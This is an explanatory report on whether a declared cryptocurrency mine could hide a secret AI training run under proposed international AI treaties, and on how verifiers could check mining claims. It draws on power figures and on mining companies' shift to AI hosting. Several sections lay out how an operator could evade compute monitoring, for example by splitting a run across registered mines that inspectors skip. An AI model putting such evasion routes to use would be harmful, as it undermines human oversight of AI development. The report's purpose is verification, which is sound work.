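# Cryptocurrency mining sites as cover for AI training, and how a mining claim can be checked

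## Background: mining, AI training and the electricity both use

Cryptocurrency mining and the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models both use electricity to run specialised chips day and night in large buildings, and both need equipment to remove the heat. A mine earns digital currency, most often Bitcoin, while a training site produces an AI model. Their electricity use can look similar when measured at the power line outside.

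This similarity matters for monitoring large AI projects. Several proposed international agreements would limit or supervise the largest ones, and heavy electricity use might help inspectors find unreported sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce such agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that a utility can easily see a steady load of 10 megawatts (MW) but cannot tell its purpose from its size alone. A cryptocurrency mine is one ordinary explanation. The US Energy Information Administration had identified 137 mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW and single sites of up to 500 MW. Finding AI sites by their electricity use therefore depends in part on being able to check that a site recorded as a mine is one.

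### How mining works

Bitcoin keeps its transactions in a public ledger, the block chain, to which some miner adds a new block about every ten minutes. The miner who adds a block collects newly issued coins and the fees on the transactions in it. To earn that right, miners compete at a guessing game built on a hash function, a procedure that turns any piece of data into a number of fixed length, the hash. The same data always gives the same hash, a tiny change in the data gives a completely different one, and nobody knows how to predict the result without doing the computation. *Mining*, the Bitcoin project's guide for developers, describes the routine:

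1. The miner's software gathers waiting transactions into a candidate block and sums it up in an 80-byte header. One field of the header, the nonce, is there only to be varied.
2. The software sends the header to the mining machine together with a target, which is simply a number.
3. The machine hashes the header with one nonce after another and compares each hash with the target.
4. If a hash falls below the target, the machine returns the successful nonce and the software publishes the block. If every nonce fails, the software alters another part of the block, which changes the header, and the machine starts again.

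The nonce can take about four billion values. A current mining machine tries them all in about 20 millionths of a second, so it needs tens of thousands of new headers every second. It discards almost all of the results.

Checking a winning nonce takes far less work than finding one. The other computers on the network hash the published header once, with the nonce supplied, and see whether the result is below the target. Satoshi Nakamoto's original Bitcoin paper (2008) bases the system on this imbalance. The average work needed to find a valid block grows exponentially with the number of leading zeros the hash must have, but a single hash is enough to verify it. The winning nonce is a proof of work, which shows that somebody used electricity to compute a great many hashes.

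Difficulty measures how low the target is, and so how many guesses a block takes on average. The Bitcoin software resets it every 2,016 blocks, or roughly every two weeks, so that blocks keep arriving about ten minutes apart. If miners plug in more machines, difficulty rises, and more machines share the same flow of blocks. The bitcoin company Blockstream puts the network's hashrate, the number of hashes computed per second, at about 1.03 billion trillion in October 2026, and estimates that mining worldwide uses 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average draw of nearly 16,000 MW.

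On a network of that size, one machine mining alone would win a block about once a century. Most miners therefore join a mining pool, a service that combines the hashrate of many participants and divides the rewards. To divide them fairly, the pool has to measure each participant's work, so it sets its own target, far easier than the network's, and asks for every header that meets it. Each such header, called a share, is a proof of work that is usually too easy to make a block but could only have come from real hashing. If the pool's target is a hundred times easier than the network's, the members will submit about a hundred shares for every block they find, and the pool can pay a hundredth of a block's proceeds for each. Now and then a share also meets the network's target, and the pool publishes it as a block. Because a single machine can submit shares all day, they record its work in far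 more detail than the block chain does.

### Training, inference and the two kinds of chip

Training is the computation that produces an AI model. A program repeatedly runs examples through a very large set of adjustable numbers, measures how far the output is from what it should be, and changes the numbers to reduce the error. A sustained computation of this kind is called a training run. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes training as often the most compute-intensive part of building a model. Inference is the running of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write software. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from further training after the initial run and from extra computation during inference. A building full of AI chips may be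 doing either job, or both at different hours.

Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of chips because no single chip could finish in a reasonable time. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers a training run of 10^27 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a run. Two of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training above that amount. The run would take about 40,000 years on one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. About 20,000 H100s could finish it in two years, drawing an average of 32 MW including cooling. Finishing in six months would take four times as many chips and four times the power.

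The chips used for AI training also have to work together. In conventional training, each machine processes part of a batch of data, then all the machines combine their corrections to the model before starting the next batch. Developers therefore prefer to keep the machines in one building with very fast links between them. Newer methods let separate groups of chips work alone for a while and exchange results less often. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could use this approach to carry out a large run together. The minimum size of a site worth checking is therefore partly a matter of judgement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets its threshold at thousands of high-end chips working for multiple months, and counts chips spread over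 many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them.

Mining and AI mostly use different chips. An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a chip built for one task, which it does faster and with less power than a general-purpose chip. The ASICs in a mine compute a single hash function and cannot train a model.

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a programmable chip that performs many calculations at once. It can train and run AI models and mine some coins, though ASICs have dominated Bitcoin mining since 2013.

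### One scale of power

A standard Bitcoin mining machine is a box about 40 centimetres long, full of ASICs and fans. Bitmain's *S21, Specifications* rates the widely used S21 at 200 trillion hashes a second and 3,500 watts, as much power as three average American homes use. Its successor, the S23, released in January 2026, draws practically the same power but computes 318 trillion hashes a second, according to the listing site ASIC Miner Value. A mine that replaces each S21 with an S23 can therefore do about 59% more hashing with practically the same amount of electricity.

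AI systems are usually built from servers with eight GPUs each. NVIDIA lists the power consumption of its DGX B300, which it sells for both training and inference, as 14.5 kilowatts. The older H100 server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts. One modern AI server therefore uses about as much electricity as four mining machines.

| | Power | Equivalent in S21 miners | Equivalent in eight-GPU B300 servers | Equivalent in average US homes |
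|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ASIC miner (S21) | 3.5 kW | 1 | about a quarter | 3 |
| One eight-GPU server (B300) | 14.5 kW | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| A 10 MW site | 10,000 kW | 2,900 | 690 (5,500 GPUs) | 8,300 |
| A 100 MW site | 100,000 kW | 29,000 | 6,900 (55,000 GPUs) | 83,000 |

The figures in the two site rows are the site's power divided by the rated power of the machines, with no allowance for cooling, so a real site would hold fewer machines. The difference is considerable for AI servers. Parshall estimates that cooling adds 30 to 110% to the power the servers draw, and uses 60%. On that assumption, 10 MW at the meter supports about 6,000 H100s, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100s, which leaves little or no power for cooling. Published estimates of how much AI hardware a given supply could run can differ by this much because of cooling assumptions alone.

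Even with the more cautious figure, AI training runs and mining sites overlap in the power they need. Parshall's two-year run would use about a third of the capacity of a 100 MW site, and some American mines are several times larger than that.

### What a mining claim is

A mining claim is an operator's statement that a site uses its electricity to mine cryptocurrency. The operator might make this claim to a utility when applying for a connection, to a government that keeps a register of mines, to investors, or one day to inspectors under a treaty. The verifier is whoever checks the claim, whether a regulator, an inspector or an auditor.

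Most work on finding hidden AI sites does not address how to check whether a declared mine is really a mine. Parshall separates two duties of an inspection regime: completeness, or knowing of every relevant chip, and correctness, or confirming that the known chips are doing what their owners declared. The paper deals only with completeness. Its count of American industrial sites large enough to conceal a 30 MW AI cluster leaves out mines, because their owners would already have declared them under a treaty. That is a sensible division of labour, but it means someone else must check the mines. If a mine's declaration is wrong and nobody tests it, a search for undeclared sites will miss it.

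Four quite different sites can carry the label of a mine.

A genuine mine uses all its power for mining, cooling and the building's other ordinary needs. Its operator may be unable to prove this quickly, because few operators keep records with inspection in mind.

An openly converted site is a former cryptocurrency mine that now does AI hosting, meaning it supplies AI customers with powered, cooled space and sometimes the chips as well. Many mining companies have converted sites this way since 2022 and told their shareholders. The conversion may cover only some of the buildings, and the site may keep its old name. A verifier who reads the company's announcements will learn of the conversion.

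A site with an out-of-date registration has changed in the same way, but some official record still shows its earlier use. A utility's customer file may date from the original connection, and a national list of mines describes the year it was compiled. The operator told the truth at the time and may have had no duty to report the change.

A mining claim is false when the operator says that the site's power goes to mining and knows that it does not. Mining is then a cover explanation, an innocent account of the site's power use that hides another use. The claim can be partly true, for example if one hall holds ASICs that mine coins and another hall is used for something else. The hidden use may also be something other than AI training. Inference would look similar from outside, and an operator might misdescribe an ordinary business for tax or licensing reasons.

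A meter reading, or even a walk through the building, could give the same results at a site with an outdated registration and at one whose operator is lying. To tell them apart, a verifier has to look in documents for what the operator said, to whom, and when. An outdated registration calls for a correction, while a false statement may call for an investigation.

### Confirming and refuting

A verifier confirms a mining claim by showing that mining accounts for the site's power, and refutes it by showing that mining cannot account for that power. A verifier can easily fail to do either.

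Suppose a site draws 100 MW and its operator produces good evidence of mining that would need 60 MW. The remaining 40 MW is unexplained power, meaning the site's measured power minus the power its verified mining needs. This evidence neither confirms nor refutes the claim that all the site's power goes to mining. The 40 MW might be going to machines that mine for a pool the verifier doesn't know about, or to machines so old that they need more electricity for the same hashes. To refute the claim, the verifier would need stronger evidence, such as a complete count of the site's mining machines showing that together they could not draw 100 MW.

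Baker and colleagues prefer to track AI chips rather than electricity, because electricity has so many other uses. A mining claim eases that difficulty because the operator has committed to a single use, and mining produces proofs that can be checked. If mining accounts for the site's whole load, no power is left for AI, and the verifier can establish this without examining any AI chips.

Any finding that mining accounts for a site's whole load has a margin of error, and at a large site that margin is large in absolute terms. An uncertainty of 5% at a 500 MW mine is 25 MW, enough on Parshall's figures to run about 15,000 H100s with their cooling. A verifier who confirms a mining claim should therefore state how many megawatts could be going to something else. Proof that a site's power does not go to mining is also not proof that it goes to training. Scher and Thiergart expect that if a well-resourced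 state is hiding what its AI chips are doing, it will be difficult to find out from outside measurements such as power consumption, so a verifier who has refuted the mining claim may still have to get inside the building to learn what the power is used for.

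## The argument that a mine could hide a training run

Anyone training a large AI model in secret would have to account for the electricity. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) include energy monitoring among ten ways to check that countries are keeping to an AI treaty. They warn that a country might defeat it by disguising data centres as other facilities that use a lot of energy, such as power plants. A cryptocurrency mine seems a more natural disguise, because it is already a building full of computers that run day and night.

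The argument that such a disguise could work has four premises:

1. A large training site shows up through its power use.
2. A mining label makes that power unremarkable.
3. A mining site can house training hardware.
4. An observer cannot cheaply tell mining from training.

Together, the four premises imply that somebody searching for AI sites by their electricity use would find this one, conclude that it was a mine, and move on. The argument needs all four. If nobody can see the site's power use, the site doesn't need the mining label. If an easy test can tell mining from training, the label works only until somebody runs the test.

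### A large training site shows up through its power use

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict AI training. The paper rates power monitoring as very useful to international inspectors looking for sites with the computing capacity of 10,000 H100s or more, and gives no rating for smaller sites. The largest sites need transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images.

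Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar limit by asking what a utility would notice in its own records. Unlike most commercial buildings, a computing site draws nearly the same power at midnight as at noon. At 10 MW, such a load is big enough to notice. At 1 MW, it resembles a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse, and at 100 kW it does not stand out among millions of ordinary American business customers.

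How large a secret training site has to be depends on what the treaty forbids. The run of 10^27 operations that Parshall considers needs about 32 MW for two years. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of that amount, and calculate that 1,000 H100s could reach the limit in under 12 days. At Parshall's allowance of 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, those chips would draw 1.6 MW, about as much as a large hospital. An operator could therefore break this treaty with little need for a mining label, but would still need one to hide a run as large as Parshall's.

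An operator might also stay out of the utility's records by generating power on site, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider relatively straightforward at any scale. Parshall excludes off-grid power from the study but notes that American plants with their own generators report their output every month, and that grid operators meter any power the plants export.

### A mining label makes that power unremarkable

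A steady 10 MW load on a utility's grid has many possible innocent explanations. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and university campuses, along with an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide. The 137 American mines belong to the same class. Their average capacity is 75 MW, so Parshall's training run would need less than half the power of an average mine and 0.3% of the power of the whole group.

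Posing as a mine would help an operator more than hiding inside another large business, because mining would explain the site's entire power use. Parshall considers operators who put AI chips behind the meter of an existing factory, and assumes that the factory must use at least five times as much power as the chips, or somebody would notice the increase. By that rule, a 32 MW cluster needs a factory that uses at least 160 MW. Only about fifty American industrial sites use power on that scale, all in heavily documented industries such as oil refining and steel.

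A mining claim also makes a more ambitious use of power data less informative. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting the energy that reaches a data centre into a rough count of the operations its chips performed. At a site that claims to be a mine, the conversion gives only an upper limit on AI computing, which assumes that none of the site's power went to mining.

The objection to this premise is that a mining label can also attract attention. The label makes a site's power use unremarkable only to someone who has no particular reason to doubt miners. A verifier who distrusted mines as a class would have a short list to check, because the United States has only 137 identified mines, compared with millions of mid-sized business electricity customers.

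### Who would check the mines

Parshall's study of the American grid estimates how many random inspections it would take to catch a hidden training run, but it leaves out data centres and mines because they are already declared. Those inspections would therefore miss a training run at a declared mine, and catching it would depend on somebody doubting the mining claim.

Suppose an operator splits the 10^27-operation run among 12 sites of 2,048 chips, with each site drawing 3.3 MW behind the meter of a larger business. Fewer than a thousand American sites are big enough to host one of these clusters. If inspectors visit a randomly chosen fraction *p* of them, the probability that they miss all 12 clusters is about (1 − *p*)^12. Reducing that to 5% requires visiting about 22% of the potential hosts. Parshall estimates that this would take 77 inspections a year for two years, assuming inspectors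 find the chips whenever they visit a site that has them.

If six of the 12 clusters are at registered mines, which these inspectors do not visit, the programme's chance of finding at least one cluster falls from 95% to 78%. If all 12 are at mines, the inspectors will find none, however many factories they visit.

Whether a treaty would make anyone check the mines depends on which chips it counts. Parshall takes the size of the largest cluster that can go undeclared from the draft by Scher and colleagues, who define three terms:

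- **Advanced computer chips** are all integrated circuits made with 28-nanometre manufacturing technology or finer.
- **AI chips** are the advanced chips designed primarily for AI, including GPUs. The term may also cover hardware designed for something else that an owner could effectively repurpose for AI.
- **A covered chip cluster** is a set of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Each country would have to keep such clusters in declared facilities open to inspection, register them within 120 days, and update the register at least every 90 days.

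These definitions do not mention mining ASICs, but the reasoning behind them implies that ASICs are not AI chips. Scher and colleagues accept that no sharp line separates AI chips from others, so they would monitor any large enough set of chips that somebody could configure to train or run AI. A chip that computes only one hash function cannot do either. The draft also measures capacity by the floating-point operations or multiplications a chip performs each second. Bitcoin's hash function uses neither, so a hall of Bitcoin ASICs of any size would have zero capacity by this measure. ASICs made at 28 nanometres or finer would still count as advanced computer chips, but the draft controls only sales of those chips to buyers outside the treaty.

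A mine that held only ASICs would therefore have nothing to declare, and an operator making a false mining claim would describe such a site. Parshall's inspectors would pass over it as a declared site, while the treaty's officials would have no declaration to check.

The gap looks easy to close on paper. A treaty could require mines to register as mines, or inspectors could keep them in the pool of sites to visit. Scher and colleagues suggest something like the second option for aluminium smelters. Inspectors might visit every smelter to check that nobody had turned it into a secret data centre.

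The draft names GPUs as AI chips, so a mine with enough GPUs would have to declare them even if it had only ever mined coins. A mine that had openly added an AI hall would have to declare that hall. Scher and colleagues would also like countries to avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computer hardware, because mixing them could make it harder to verify what the AI chips are doing. They concede that the inconvenience of separating the two may outweigh the benefit, so a half-converted mine might well be allowed to stay as it is.

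### A mining site can house training hardware

Mining companies have openly converted sites for AI, so the switch is possible, although training hardware needs different cooling and networks and often a new building. A secret operator would have more trouble getting the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect that investigators could also trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. Parshall's training run needs about 20,000 chips, or 2% of those.

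The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to reduce the number of AI chips that are unaccounted for. Monitors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, while national authorities would use sales records, interviews and inspections to find the chips already in circulation. If both efforts succeeded, a mine's operator could not secretly obtain a large number of chips to hide behind a mining claim.

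Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. They are less hopeful about finding existing chips, especially at small sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China alone. The premise is therefore strongest in the first years of a treaty, when the locations of many chips sold before it are still unknown, and it should weaken as those chips wear out or become obsolete.

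### An observer cannot cheaply tell the two uses apart

Satellite images provide more information than an electricity total, at least for big sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a 10 MW AI site can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on a much larger building. An image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. However, Koopmanschap and Barten compare data centres with ordinary commercial buildings. A mine also produces a lot of heat that must be removed, so their evidence does not show that a satellite could distinguish it from an AI site. Detailed power readings may work better, since in Parshall's models power use rises and falls regularly during training but not during mining.

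The premise is much weaker for anyone who can enter the building. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that does not yet exist. Visiting all 137 identified American mines would be a small job compared with the roughly 30,000 workplace inspections that the US safety regulator OSHA carries out each year.

One visit might not be enough, because an operator could move or disguise the chips. Parshall calculates that if a visit to the right site has a 50% chance of success, inspectors looking for a single hidden site must go through the whole pool 4.4 times to have a 95% chance of finding it. For 137 mines, that comes to about 600 visits over two years, still a modest number. The calculation assumes the visits are independent, but Parshall warns that chips well hidden from one inspector are likely to be well hidden from the next.

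The site's own staff would also know about the AI servers. Parshall estimates that such servers need at least one hands-on repair a year for every 16 chips, so a cluster of 20,000 chips would need at least 1,250 repairs a year. Each repair requires a technician, who can see that the machine is not a miner and might tell someone.

Access can also be difficult for legal reasons. An American regulator might obtain an administrative warrant, but an inspector from another country can get the right to enter only through a treaty. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a council initially made up of the United States and China approves challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that one side suspects.

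More precise inspections also cost more money. If a supposed mine contains no mining machines, one thorough visit should expose it. If a real 100 MW mine also contains 1,000 H100s, they use only 1.6% of its power, so inspectors have to account for the site's power more precisely than that. At a 500 MW mine, the share falls to 0.3%. The premise that a mine could hide a training run is mostly wrong for wholly fake mines, but much closer to the truth for real mines with a small AI cluster inside.

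### Why an operator would bother

Even if all four premises hold, an operator would still need a reason to lie. AI hosting is legal and common, so an operator with 100 MW and a building full of AI chips can normally advertise them. Calling the site a mine would put off customers, mislead investors and create a false record that somebody might later discover.

Parshall uses a simple rule from the theory of inspections that makes the point more exact. A rational operator cheats only if the probability of being caught is less than

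gain ÷ (gain + penalty),

where the gain is what the operator gets by cheating successfully. If AI hosting is legal, secrecy gains the operator almost nothing, the fraction is close to zero, and even a slight risk of discovery is enough to deter a lie. If a treaty bans large training runs and the operator values the resulting model at nine times the penalty, the fraction is 0.9. Inspectors then need at least a 90% chance of catching the operator.

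An operator therefore gains from a false mining label only where the law restricts training or requires operators to declare it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would do both. Its ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about three times the permitted amount of computation, and its approval and monitoring rules would apply to runs as small as a hundredth of the ban's threshold. But the draft remains a proposal, and Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will to adopt it did not exist. Restrictions on chips could create a similar motive sooner, because an operator holding smuggled GPUs may want to misdescribe them even where training is lawful.

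None of the cases of hidden electricity loads that Parshall collected from nine countries involved AI training at a claimed mine. The hidden load was always a cryptocurrency mine or a cannabis farm, and usually it was a mine concealed behind a household account or a bypassed meter. This is weak evidence that nobody has used a mine to hide AI training, because almost all of these operators were stealing power or paying the wrong tariff, which gave the utility its own reason to investigate. The utility would have no such reason to investigate an operator who ran a registered mine and paid its bills.

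## How mining companies moved into AI hosting after 2022

Companies that mined Ethereum entered the AI business with GPUs, which they could rent to AI developers. Bitcoin mining companies owned ASICs, which cannot run AI, but they also owned land with a large supply of electricity.

### GPU miners after Ethereum stopped mining

Until 2022 Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, ran on proof of work, as Bitcoin still does. Many Ethereum miners used GPUs because its hash function needed a lot of fast memory, which GPUs have. On 15 September 2022 the network switched to proof of stake, a change its developers called the Merge. Under proof of stake, people who want to add blocks lock up coins as a deposit and the software chooses among them at random, so nobody has to search for a winning hash. The switch ended Ethereum mining, and most GPU miners lost their main income.

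Miners could sell their GPUs, mine smaller coins, or rent the GPUs out for other uses. Smolaks (2025), in *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories*, notes that some miners had already begun renting out GPUs for research or for rendering (computing the images for films and animation).

CoreWeave moved early. It began in 2017 as an Ethereum miner called Atlantic Crypto. By 2019 it had taken its present name and started renting out GPUs, so it already had another business when the Merge ended Ethereum mining. It grew mainly by buying new data-centre GPUs, because old mining cards generally lack the memory and fast links that large training runs need. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 23% as AI Revenue Surges 52%* puts CoreWeave's investment in one quarter of 2026 at $6.42 billion.

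HIVE Digital Technologies, a Canadian company, had mined Ethereum with GPUs and Bitcoin with ASICs. It kept the Bitcoin business and began renting out some of its GPUs. The change has been slow. *Bitcoin Miners Now Earn a Third of Their Revenue From AI* (Daodu, 2026) reports that HIVE's chief executive described the company in August 2026 as "10% AI and 90% Bitcoin mining", on its way to 40% AI and 60% mining. Its revenue from high-performance computing (HPC), the industry's usual heading for AI work, was $8.8 million in the quarter to September.

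That revenue implies a small site. TheEnergyMag estimates that HIVE's AI business earned about $924 per megawatt-hour of electricity in the previous quarter. At that rate, $8.8 million corresponds to an average draw of just over 4 MW, well below the 10 MW that Koopmanschap and Barten consider large enough for a utility to notice.

### What Bitcoin miners had to offer

Smolaks writes that miners had land zoned for industry and access to plenty of cheap power, both of which AI companies wanted. A large mine already has a high-voltage line, a substation to bring the voltage down, and an agreement with the utility on how many megawatts it can draw. A developer starting with an empty field might wait years for the same connection. Miners had chosen their sites for cheap power and cared little about being near customers. These sites suit AI training, which doesn't require fast responses to users.

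According to Smolaks, some of the largest mining companies began hosting AI hardware around 2020, and the shift became more pronounced after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The companies could seldom use their old buildings without changes. Many mines had no backup power, and some kept their machines outdoors under little more than a roof.

Some former miners became landlords whose tenants bring their own chips, while others became cloud providers, which buy GPUs and sell computing time on them. Cloud providers take in more revenue from the same electricity because their customers also pay for the chips. TheEnergyMag estimates that the median landlord took in about $175 per megawatt-hour in the second quarter of 2026, and the median cloud provider about $941.

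### Core Scientific

Core Scientific was one of the largest Bitcoin miners in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2022, after the price of bitcoin had collapsed and its power costs had risen. It kept mining while it renegotiated its debts, and its business was still entirely mining when it left bankruptcy in January 2024. In 2023 it earned $390.3 million from its own machines and $112.1 million from hosting machines for other miners, according to Core Scientific's *Segment Reporting* (2026), a note to its annual accounts.

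CoreWeave had plenty of customers for its GPUs and needed somewhere to put the hardware. In June 2024 it signed twelve-year contracts with Core Scientific for 200 MW, and it enlarged the order several times. Core Scientific's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator, announced one of these additions, a further 70 MW at the company's site in Denton, Texas. In July 2025 CoreWeave offered to buy Core Scientific, whose shareholders voted the deal down that October. By the time Core Scientific published its results for 2025, the contracts came to about 590 MW, for delivery by early 2027.

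Core Scientific's accounts for 2023 to 2025 and the quarterly results it published in July (Core Scientific, 2026) show how quickly the business changed. The percentages in the table are calculated from those figures.

| Period | AI hosting revenue | Mining revenue | AI share of revenue | AI share of electricity spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $502.4 million | 0% | 0% |
| 2024 | $24.4 million | $486.3 million | 5% | 3% |
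| 2025 | $65.4 million | $253.6 million | 21% | 11% |
| January to March 2026 | $77.5 million | $37.7 million | 67% | 41% |
| April to June 2026 | $136.7 million | $27.5 million | 83% | 63% |

Electricity spending is a better guide than revenue to what the sites were doing, although power prices differ from site to site. In the second quarter of 2026, AI hosting brought in five-sixths of the company's revenue, but mining still accounted for more than a third of its power bill. Revenue alone would make the conversion look much further along than it was.

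Mining revenue can also be misleading because it depends on the price of bitcoin. Core Scientific mined 55% fewer bitcoins in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, but its revenue from its own mining fell by only 16% because the average price had risen 88%. The number of coins mined is an imperfect measure of a company's hashing too, since it depends on the company's share of the network's total hashing.

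Core Scientific also describes its AI business in megawatts, and the figure depends on which stage of a project it is counting:

- **Leased** capacity is what tenants have signed for. Core Scientific put this at about 1.1 gigawatts (1,100 MW) in July 2026. Besides CoreWeave's 590 MW, it included about 530 MW at five sites under 15-year agreements with the chip designer AMD.
- **Energised** capacity has live power. Core Scientific had energised about 350 MW for CoreWeave when it reported its 2025 results.
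- **Billed** capacity is what tenants are paying for. Core Scientific reported 225 MW for the first quarter of 2026 and 395 MW for the second.

More than 100 MW was therefore live but not yet earning rent in early 2026. An inspector who visited one of those halls might have found a working power supply but few or no chips. Billed capacity may also exceed the power a tenant uses, since the tenant pays a licence fee for its space and a separate charge for electricity, and may draw less power than it has reserved.

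Core Scientific was billing for 485 MW by 30 September 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026), which drew on the company's earnings release. That is about 15 times the power of the two-year training run that Parshall considers. AI hosting supplied $215.4 million of the quarter's $232.9 million in revenue, or 92%. The company had been losing money on mining, spending $33.7 million in the second quarter to earn $21.5 million from its own machines. It plans to stop mining Bitcoin by 31 December 2026, according to PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI as Pure-Play Bitcoin* (2026).

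A conversion on this scale shows up in a company's accounts. Core Scientific's capital expenditure was $797.5 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $985.1 million in the third. Shareholders and lenders would almost certainly ask a listed company what it was building with that much money. A private or government-owned company might never have to publish the figures.

### The industry in 2026

Few miners have gone as far as Core Scientific. In November 2026, Alexandre Schmidt of CoinShares, an investment firm that follows listed miners, estimated that these miners earned about a third of their revenue from AI hosting and that the share might reach half by the end of the year (Daodu). The share varies widely between companies. TeraWulf, which is building data centres in New York and Kentucky, earned $63 million, or about 83% of its revenue, from high-performance computing leases in the third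 quarter, according to *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026). CleanSpark, another large miner, has signed a $6.6 billion AI lease.

A company that earns a third of its revenue from AI can use less than a third of its electricity for AI. For example, it might earn the other two-thirds by mining with the S21 Pro, a more efficient version of the S21, which brings in $113 per megawatt-hour by TheEnergyMag's calculation. AI would then use about a quarter of the company's electricity if it is a landlord earning the median rent, but only about 6% if it is a cloud provider earning the median price for computing.

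The decline in mining itself is harder to quantify because the published percentages measure different things. TheEnergyMag estimates that the public miners it follows lost 56 EH/s, or 15%, of their realised hashrate in the first half of 2026. Realised hashrate is the hashing that machines actually did, rather than what they could do if all were running. The same article's 10% figure covers the whole Bitcoin network over the same period, including private miners. Its title gives a third figure, 23%, whose scope the text does not explain. The 15% is therefore the figure to use for public companies.

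The two explained figures are consistent. If 56 EH/s was 15% of the public miners' hashrate, they started the year with about 370 EH/s. Assuming the network was about as large in June as Blockstream estimated for October, these companies did roughly a third of the world's Bitcoin hashing and accounted for about half of the network's decline. Miners outside the group must have cut back too. Some machines may also have gone to private owners who kept them running, which would lower the public companies' total but not the network's.

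S21 machines running at 17.5 joules per trillion hashes would draw about 980 MW, excluding cooling, to produce 56 EH/s. This roughly indicates how much electricity the public miners released, but not how much AI capacity they added. TheEnergyMag believes they were redirecting much of the power to AI. However, a miner may also switch machines off because mining is no longer profitable, and a hall under reconstruction uses very little power for either purpose.

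Some companies are still primarily miners. American Bitcoin's latest results included no AI plan, and PRISM MarketView counts it and BitFuFu among the few companies still built around Bitcoin. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MARA Holdings Q3 2026* (2026) reports that MARA mined 24.4 bitcoins a day in the third quarter of 2026, up from 23.3 a year earlier. MARA also has two data-centre leases in preparation. The rise in output does not prove that MARA added machines, because a miner also earns a larger share of new bitcoins when others leave the network.

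These figures cover whole companies, so they do not show which mines have switched to AI. If a company earns 83% of its revenue from AI, a verifier has reason to ask about each of its mines. But a mining claim concerns one site, so a lease announcement that names the site, such as Core Scientific's notice about Denton, is much more useful.

### Mining and AI behind one connection

A site can be both a mine and an AI data centre for months or years while its owner converts it. Suppose a 100 MW mine has five halls of 20 MW each, and the owner rebuilds them one at a time. Halfway through, two halls run AI, two still mine and one is empty. The utility's meter shows 80 MW at that point and returns to 100 MW when the conversion is finished, the same reading as when the whole site was mining.

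If an 80 MW mining site were halfway through converting to AI hosting, 40 MW would be unexplained until the owner produced the AI leases. A meter on each hall would show how much electricity went to mining and how much to AI. Without these meters, the verifier has to estimate the mining load from other evidence, and any error carries over to the estimate of the AI load.

Core Scientific as a company was in this mixed state in July 2026, though perhaps not every site was. It listed 11 facilities in seven states and was still converting the ones that mined. Some mixed sites may never finish converting. A landlord with one AI tenant might keep mining with the power that tenant has not leased until a second tenant arrives.

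A company can also rebrand before its sites change. In 2024, Applied Digital, a company in North Dakota that hosted mining machines, removed every mention of cryptocurrency from its website, presumably for marketing reasons. By Smolaks's account, it still had more than 100 MW of mining at the time. It then announced a 250 MW AI campus for CoreWeave. A verifier who relied on the website would have mistaken a mining business for an AI business, the opposite of the mistake that a false mining claim would cause.

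### Why registrations fall behind

AI companies want old mining sites because they already have an electrical connection, which also helps to explain why official records go out of date. A new connection requires an application, and the utility will ask what it is for. An owner who installs AI servers on an existing connection and stays within the agreed limit may have no reason to apply for anything. The customer's name, the address and the maximum load can all stay the same.

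Expansion is more likely to create a new record. When Core Scientific planned a site of about 430 MW in Hunt County, Texas, the state's grid operator had to approve a schedule for connecting it. The company also added about 300 MW at its existing sites in Dalton, Georgia, and Pecos, Texas, and a utility would normally have to agree to increases of that size. Officials are most likely to miss a conversion that needs no extra power.

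Even a short delay can make a list of mines inaccurate. The Energy Information Administration published its count of American mines in February 2024, four months before CoreWeave signed its first twelve-year contracts with Core Scientific. A list from that month could have correctly described all of Core Scientific's operating sites as mines. If the company keeps to its plan, that description will be wrong for all of them less than three years later.

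### What a landlord knows about its tenant

Once AI servers have replaced the mining machines, the site's owner may not know what the servers compute. As the landlord, it knows who signed the lease, how much capacity the tenant reserved and how much cooling the tenant needs. It also knows how much electricity the tenant uses, because it bills the tenant for it. Core Scientific passed $35.1 million in power charges on to its AI tenants in the second quarter of 2026, without a markup.

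The tenant or the tenant's customers own the chips, software and data. The landlord can provide power and cooling without access to any of them, and a tenant with valuable models has good reason to refuse access. A landlord who tells an inspector that it doesn't know whether a tenant is training models may well be telling the truth.

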